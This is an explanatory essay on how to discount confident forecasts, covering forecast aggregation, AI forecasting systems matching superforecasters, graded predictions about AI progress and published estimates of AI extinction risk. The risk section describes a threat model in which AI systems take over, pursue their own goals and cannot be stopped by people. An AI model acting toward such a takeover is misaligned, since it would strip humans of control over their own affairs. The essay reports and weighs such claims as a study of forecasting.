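Suppose five analysts start from even odds on an event. They have all read a public report that doubles the odds, and each has also found one private clue that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each analyst says 3 to 1, or 75%, so the average is 75%. But anyone who knew all the clues would multiply 2 by 1.5 five times and get odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%. If each analyst had reached 3 to 1 with no evidence in common, the combined odds would be 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If they had all seen the same report and the same clue, the combined probability would be 75%, and the average would be right.

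Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) turned this idea into a formal model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*. In the model, each expert sees part of the relevant information, and the experts' average forecast is compared with that of an imaginary "oracle" who sees everything that any of them sees. The more information the experts have between them, and the less of it they share, the further their average typically has to move towards 0% or 100% to match the oracle's forecast. Some adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to harm in the model, unless all the forecasts are identical.

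Moving an averaged forecast away from 50% is called extremizing. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. First, forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay nearer to 50% than they would if they had all of it. Second, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so mistakes near either end mostly go towards the middle. If nine people say 95% and a tenth misreads the question and says 45%, the average drops to 90%, and nobody can say 145% to balance it. The median, the middle forecast, stays at 95%, which is a good reason to prefer it.

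Pushing the average forecast toward 0% or 100% can go badly wrong. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that whoever combines the forecasts has to choose the size of the push, which adds another possible source of error. The model by Satopää and colleagues also assumes that each expert is well calibrated, which they admit may be unrealistic. If five of Friedman's officials each say 90%, doubling the log odds of their raw average gives 99%. Correcting each official's estimate first lowers it to 57%. If their evidence is separate, multiplying their corrected odds, starting from even odds, gives 80%. If they all attended the same briefing, the combined estimate stays at 57%.

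The direction of the push also depends on the probability the experts started from. Suppose an event normally happens 5% of the time, and two experts with separate evidence have each raised their estimate to 20%. Combining their evidence gives 54%, because each found reason to think the event is more likely than usual. Pushing their average away from 50% would instead lower it to about 6%.

A listener who has heard from three or four experts but doesn't know what they have read should take the median of their corrected probabilities without adjusting it further.

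### Step four: compare the result with an outside forecast

The easiest forecast to make without relying on the expert comes from how often the event has happened before, or from the recent trend. Tetlock's simple trend formulas beat the experts he studied, so a listener whose estimate is far from the trend should be able to say what the experts know that the trend leaves out.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and markets such as Polymarket publish probabilities for many public questions. Suppose the listener has reached 36% after hearing the economist, and a busy platform gives 20%. The economist was on television, so the platform's forecasters have probably heard her too and allowed for what she said. Averaging the two numbers would therefore count her opinion twice. The listener should move most of the way to 20%, unless the economist has evidence that she has not made public.

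Until recently, it was hard to check an expert's claim about a question that no forecasting platform covered, because hiring skilled forecasters is slow and expensive. AI forecasting systems have made this easier. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, or about a year of model progress, and projected that the models would catch up that November.

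AI systems may have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores both on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that scores for systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no model had done before. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines forecasts from several models.

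The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute extrapolates to compare them with newer systems, which it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

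It also suggests that the AI systems may be copying market prices. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an analysis from August, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying is acceptable on questions that have a market, because a system that matches a good market is still a good check, but it is more worrying on questions that have none.

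Metaculus runs a test that avoids both problems. Its human professionals and the bots forecast the same new questions at nearly the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The ten professionals can read and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another, so luck in the selection does not inflate the bots' scores.

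In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026), Wilson reports that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability for it. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the professionals giving the right answer 70% and the bots giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 70% against 57%.

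| Season | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Larger teams don't always forecast better. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and adding weak forecasters to a strong group made it worse.

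Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but he identifies two kinds of question that call for more caution. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a city adopted it. Forecasts of AI progress, by both people and machines, have also been too low every year.

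de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind about AI forecasters within a year. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is candid about their faults. They sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too sure of their reasoning. He shares Paul Poast's view that a bare probability is hard to act on, so a listener should ask the system for its reasons too, then look for them in what the expert said.

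Anyone can use the checklist that Metaculus gives its own bots, which *FutureEval Spring Results* reprints. Before giving a probability, the bot writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The checklist also includes a reminder to give extra weight to things staying as they are. A listener can do this for the recession in five minutes, and she may find that the economist never mentioned how the year could pass without one.

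### When discounting is a mistake

An astronomer's certainty about the date of an eclipse needs no correction, and neither does an expert's certainty about what her field has long settled. Applying the officials' line to a geologist's statement that the Earth is billions of years old would treat a result from decades of testing like a guess in a classroom survey.

Forecasters who get fast, clear feedback, such as meteorologists, also deserve to be taken at face value on the questions where they get it. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster tells a shopkeeper that the river has a 90% chance of flooding her shop. Moving her stock costs £40,000, and a flood would ruin £60,000 of it, so moving is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 67%. She has read that experts are overconfident, so she cuts the 90% to 57% and leaves the stock where it is. Her expected loss is £54,000, £14,000 more than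 the cost of moving. By the Brier score, her error is as bad as believing an official's 90% when the true chance is 57%, because both estimates are 33 percentage points out.

Groups with a good record can also be right to be certain. Good Judgment reports that before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters held at 100% that the Fed would cut interest rates, while markets were in the low 90s and an AI system dropped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. Capping the superforecasters at the officials' 75% would have given a worse forecast than the market price. This is one success, picked by the company that sells the forecasts, and forecasters who keep saying 100% will eventually get a very bad score. But it shows that a cap based on one group can be wrong for another.

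Discounting gives the worst results when applied to small probabilities based on counted outcomes. Suppose an airline engineer says that a flight has a one in a million chance of crashing. The officials' line turns this into about 3%, which is 30,000 times higher. The engineer's number is based on the outcomes of millions of flights, whereas the officials' low numbers were based on intuition.

Pulling every expert to 50% removes the differences between experts along with their excess certainty, and those differences are the most useful thing a listener has. An economist who is certain about everything and one who is certain once a year would both come out near 50%, as would an astronomer predicting an eclipse and an astrologer predicting a war. The listener would then have to choose between them on some other basis, probably which of them she already agreed with.

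## How confident claims about AI capabilities have turned out

People who make confident claims about AI usually have a product to sell or a reputation as a sceptic, so listeners have reason to discount what both groups say. Enough of these claims can now be checked to test those discounts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists some of the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 the site had graded five of them, four as misses and one as a hit.

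### Claims that AI would arrive sooner

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the profession is short of staff.

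Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad, and a student who followed it would have passed up a secure career. But the number of employed radiologists is weak evidence about the claim he called obvious, that software would read scans better than radiologists. Radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals can use good software without employing fewer of them. Hinton also said it might take ten years, which people who retell the story usually leave out.

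Elon Musk said in an April 2024 interview that AI smarter than any one human would "probably" arrive around the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. The Ledger counts both as misses, but its headings make the two men sound more certain than they were. Musk's "probably" left room for a miss, and Altman said only that something was possible, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. Neither gave a number that anyone could score.

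In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more specific prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger grades this as a miss too, but people dispute the grade because he didn't say whose code he meant. Critics took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading he was wrong. In October 2025 Amodei said the figure was already true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Nobody counts all the world's code, and the narrower claim rests on Anthropic's own figures. It is also unclear who "writes" a line that a programmer requests, corrects and approves. Anyone who wants to hold a speaker to such a claim should settle these points before the deadline.

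One success in five claims doesn't justify giving every bold claim about AI a 20% chance of being right. A true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 70% could produce that result, and the site chose the claims because they were attention-getting. All five also predicted that something would happen soon. A collection of claims that AI would never do something would have had a different success rate.

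### Claims that it would not

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and prominent critic of current AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about distances between points. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive". *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,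 the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Marcus has since written on X that there was no evidence that success on mathematical problems, whose answers are easy to verify, carries over to everything else. Whether it does is a reasonable question, but "pure fantasy" was a claim about mathematics. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeated his older claim that "pure scaling" has failed to produce human-level AI. This could still be right, since recent models improved through new training methods and longer reasoning as well as greater size. A listener should judge the three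 claims separately.

In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained on text alone, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. As with Hinton, the part of his view that people could check proved wrong. The most important part, that human-level AI is about a decade away, is still pending on the Ledger.

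Sceptics can keep their claims from becoming false as AI improves by stating when they apply. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that no language model could yet match top human forecasters on questions about politics and society. He was probably right then, and he acknowledged it when the models came close.

The discounts from the previous section would have helped with "pure fantasy". If the phrase means a 1% chance, halving the log odds gives 9%, and the line fitted to the national security officials gives 21%. A listener could also ask how often each man would have said the same thing if he were wrong. Schmidt is usually optimistic about AI and Marcus usually doubtful, so neither statement should have changed her earlier view much.

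Both optimists and sceptics about AI tend to explain away their failed predictions. When a predicted date passes, its defenders say that the event is still coming. People who said that AI would never do something tend to say later that they never denied it could, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving the hardest problems in mathematics would be "the time to panic". Both excuses resemble those Tetlock heard from his political experts.

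### The olympiad gold medal

The Ledger's one hit came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI. He disagreed with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, over whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best high-school students. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. An OpenAI model got the same score.

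When Christiano wrote up the disagreement in 2022, he put his own probability of an AI winning gold below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%, so the word "hit" overstates how firmly Yudkowsky had predicted the medal. If their probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. A listener who had trusted them equally should now give two-to-one odds that Yudkowsky had the better picture of how fast AI was moving. If no AI had won, the odds would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and she should hardly have changed her mind.

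Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants worked alone at first and later in teams, and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

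By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
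| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Halving the superforecasters' log odds would have raised their average forecast from 9.7% to 25%, about what the experts said without any correction. But correcting every forecast in the tournament this way would have been a mistake, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and an algorithm that predicted no change beat the typical participant. The superforecasters' caution helped their accuracy on most subjects but hurt it on AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

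Experts may have done better than superforecasters on AI because people who work on a technology expect more from it, and not because they understood AI better. High expectations make forecasts more accurate when progress is fast, but on climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast, experts were further off than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

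A harder test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Participants also estimated the risk of human extinction, but their estimates were unrelated to their accuracy on the 38 questions.

### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, a team led by Katja Grace has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. Scott Alexander graded the early rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did very well. Of the milestones he could score, AI reached six earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

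Grace repeated the questions in 2022. AI had already reached, or went on to reach, nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers surveyed had expected. Eight of the nine fell outside their 90% ranges, so those ranges were far too narrow. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 researchers had been partly lucky. People who do not know when something will happen tend to give a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty, whatever the current date. He mentions "Platt's Law", an old joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when asked about every occupation, they said 2138.

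*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median date for machines doing every task better than humans was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

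A median of 2054 is not necessarily too certain, since a researcher could think a problem will probably take 30 years and still give a 10% chance to the next two. It is more worrying that so few people gave the next two years much weight. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thought that answering hard questions with known answers might be very different from finding new ideas.

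How well other groups did depended partly on the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That has happened, but the forecast doesn't show whether these experts expected it in 2026 or 2039. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2035. With only 17 forecasters, that is weak evidence, and the strict terms could delay the answer by years after the mathematics is done.

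Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. As recently as July, they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Mathematicians were also surprised. After OpenAI published more than a hundred solutions in October, Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

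The AI system Claude did no better. When asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days, it said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest error was overlooking that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. The fact that someone asks a question can be evidence about the answer, and an AI system used to check an expert's claim may miss very recent news.

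People can also overreact to a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's odds of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thought 5% had been too low but the jump was too large.

### Who was furthest off

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a listener would have done well to assume that anything company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18.

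He includes his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

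Todd gives two reasons why he forecast too little progress. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, though odds better reflect how hard it is to improve a score. Going from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, and so does going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two will forecast much too little progress.

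Todd argued in early 2025 that AI might match people at most things by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. But his figures can be checked, and he also reports that most forecasters were right not to expect AI to have large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Company leaders came closer than superforecasters, even though they profit from optimism and superforecasters are rewarded for accuracy. The leaders know what their unreleased models can do, which may explain the difference. But they also predict fast progress nearly all the time, so they will look good in any period of fast progress, whether or not they know anything special. Eighteen months of results cannot separate these explanations. Climate experts in the 2022 tournament were also optimistic about their technology, and they were wrong.

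A leader's claim is stronger evidence when it is specific, because an executive may say "AI will transform science" in any year but is much less likely to name a problem and a date without a reason. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. Forecasters on the expert panel who gave high chances often cited this statement, while those who gave low chances mostly ignored it or dismissed company announcements in general. The problem, Navier–Stokes, was solved 20 months later, though by OpenAI. A listener who dismissed Hassabis's claim because he stood to benefit from it would have lost one of the best clues available.

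### A group that was mostly right

Some forecasters did get the pace right. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior and found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the median answers with the results.

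| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
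| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the first five rows, which measure skill, the median forecast was close on two, somewhat off on two and 20 points too low on Cybench. The forecasters expected far more public concern than there was, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

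The FrontierMath forecast was especially good. The survey respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, answering more than half a year later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026 and was still more bullish than most of his panel. The respondents had some help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. But other forecasters also knew about o3 and did worse.

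The survey attracted people who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it, and progress that year happened to match their expectations. The same group could do badly in a slower year. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### A missed date and a false claim

*AI 2027* shows that a forecast's date can move a lot without settling whether the event will happen. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the prediction, but the group later added that it was only their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over the following decades can have 2027 as her most likely year and still expect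 superintelligence to arrive well after it.

By February 2026 the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress they could measure was at about 65% of the pace they had described, and they later raised this to 75%. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called AI's speed-up of AI research "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would come before 2029. It was too early in February to conclude that the scenario had failed, and the prediction about 2027 remains open.

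A listener who discounts a claim about a date should therefore spread most of the remaining probability over later years. Suppose a speaker is 90% sure that AI will do some task by the end of next year, and a listener cuts this to 40%. If she treats the other 60% as "never", a missed deadline will convince her that the task is impossible.

| When it happens | Listener's estimate today | After next year passes without it |
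|---|---|---|
| Next year | 40% | 0% |
| The year after | 25% | 42% |
| The three years after that | 15% | 25% |
| Later or never | 20% | 33% |

The last column divides each remaining figure by the 60% that is left. The miss makes both the following year and "later or never" more likely than they were. Each further miss should count against the speaker, since a prediction that slips by a year every year no longer indicates when the event will happen. Researchers predicted in 2016 that AI would beat Angry Birds in four years, and in 2022 that it would do so in two, but it still hadn't happened when Alexander checked.

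Discounting "never" works differently because the probability can't move to later dates. If a sceptic is 99% sure that AI won't do something in the next ten years, halving the log odds lowers this to 91% and raises the chance that it will from 1% to 9%. Discounting a sceptic's claim therefore makes dramatic change in the near future more likely, whereas discounting an enthusiast's claim makes it less likely.

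The correction also depends on the period it is applied to. Suppose an expert gives an event a 1% chance in each of the next ten years, which is 9.6% over the decade. Halving the log odds of the decade figure raises it to 25%. Halving the log odds for each year separately raises the yearly chance to 9%, or 62% over the decade. A listener should choose the period that matters for her decision and correct only the probability for that period.

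### What the famous claims leave out

Most of the named claims in this section are well known because of how they turned out. People repeat "pure fantasy" because AI solved the problems, and they repeat Hinton's remark because hospitals kept hiring. People rarely collect the dull predictions that came true, so the famous ones cannot show how often Hinton or Marcus is right. A fair test would list everything a speaker predicted over several years, with dates, before checking the outcomes. Even the AI Forecast Ledger's list had shrunk from 12 forecasts to 11 by its September issue, and the number marked "on track" had risen from one to three.

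The group forecasts are a better sample, but they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Most were too slow because AI improved faster after 2024 than it had before. The forecasters' hundreds of errors came from that one surprise, like those of the finance chiefs who all missed the crash of 2008. If progress slows, the groups that looked best in 2026 could look worst a few years later.

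Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about what AI can do on a test or a mathematical problem. Claims about its effects on jobs and public opinion have more often been too bold, as with radiologists, Altman's agents and the public's worries about technology. The pattern is loose, and revenue is a clear exception, since it grew faster than almost anyone expected. A claim that AI will soon be able to do some task therefore deserves more credit than a claim that the people who do it will soon be out of work.

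## How to weigh confident claims about AI risk

Claims that AI will destroy humanity have no scored record that could be used to recalibrate them. If such a claim comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and if it gives a deadline of 2100, nobody can show that it was wrong until then. Using another group's record gives implausible results. The line fitted to Friedman's national security officials would raise a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% to about 14%, only because some officers did badly on a classroom survey.

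The rest of the method still works. A listener can work out exactly what someone is claiming, ask whether they would have said it regardless of the evidence, check whether the people who agree with them have separate evidence, and judge how likely the argument is to be sound.

### What people have claimed

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call it "p(doom)". The table gives some of the best-known estimates.

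| Speaker | Stated chance | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom" | None given |
| Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Certain, in their book's title | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years, with development as fast as possible |
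| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | A catastrophe | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None given |

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports Yampolskiy's figure and LeCun's remark, and warns that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation to others. Yudkowsky's figure comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Aaronson (2026) calls the title of Yudkowsky's book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, self-explanatory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports the figure that Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave in 2023. He may have changed his mind since.

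*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9% instead of 99.99%. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the odds by ten, so it should take as much evidence as moving from 50% to 91%. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish the two figures for an event that has never happened, so a listener can read both as "nearly certain".

Hinton treats his 10% estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as a guess. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September he told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports that in the same interview he said nobody knew how to make the estimate, but that 1% would be a silly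 answer. Those two remarks are consistent only if he means that a very low estimate needs good evidence, which nobody has. He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it could come within ten.

Christiano's statement is the most alarming of those that name a date. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in his sense could leave humanity alive. The subtitle of Wells' article, "AI will probably kill most of us", expresses more certainty than anything Christiano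 said about takeover.

A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If nothing weaker could take over, these figures imply that superintelligence built without such precautions would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

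Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 10% are very different claims, because Hubinger's covers ten years, or about 1% a year if spread evenly, and Christiano's covers a single year. The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as its dates. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and that there is a 40% chance of anyone building it by 2050, would put the risk by 2050 at 38%. Someone who thinks governments will prevent superintelligence can agree with most of Yudkowsky and Soares' book and still be fairly hopeful.

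Estimates also change as people repeat them. Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but Scribner (2026), *Enough predictions*, gives it as the chance of "societal collapse". The Chinese report attributes Hubinger's figure to his colleague Jacob Coxon. Anyone weighing a claim should first find the speaker's original statement.

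The dismissals are vaguer than the warnings. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, said in September that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science", but he offered no number of his own. LeCun calls every estimate a wild guess. His comparison with nuclear risk is less reassuring than it sounds, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Something a lot less likely than that could still have a 1% chance.

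### Surveys and the tournament

Surveys avoid the bias toward people who became famous for striking estimates, but their results also differ widely. In the table, the Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the language models' figure from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

| Group | Median estimate | Outcome and period |
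|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline |
| Audience at a Harvard event | About 50% | Much the same |
| 241 AI language models, 2026 | 10% | Same question as the researchers |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 |

The researchers' average was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high numbers. If 80 people say 5% and 20 say 60%, the median is 5% and the average is 16%. A campaigner who quotes the average and a sceptic who quotes the median are both reporting the survey correctly. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI and extinction, so its 50% is weak evidence of what other people think.

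The language models agreed far more closely than people do, with the middle 90% of their answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But they learned from much of the same text, including the estimates in the tables above, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

Looser definitions of catastrophe produce frightening headlines. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one in five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing harm that could kill millions, within five years. The study behind it, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of those risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died, and a single bad hurricane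 can cost that much.

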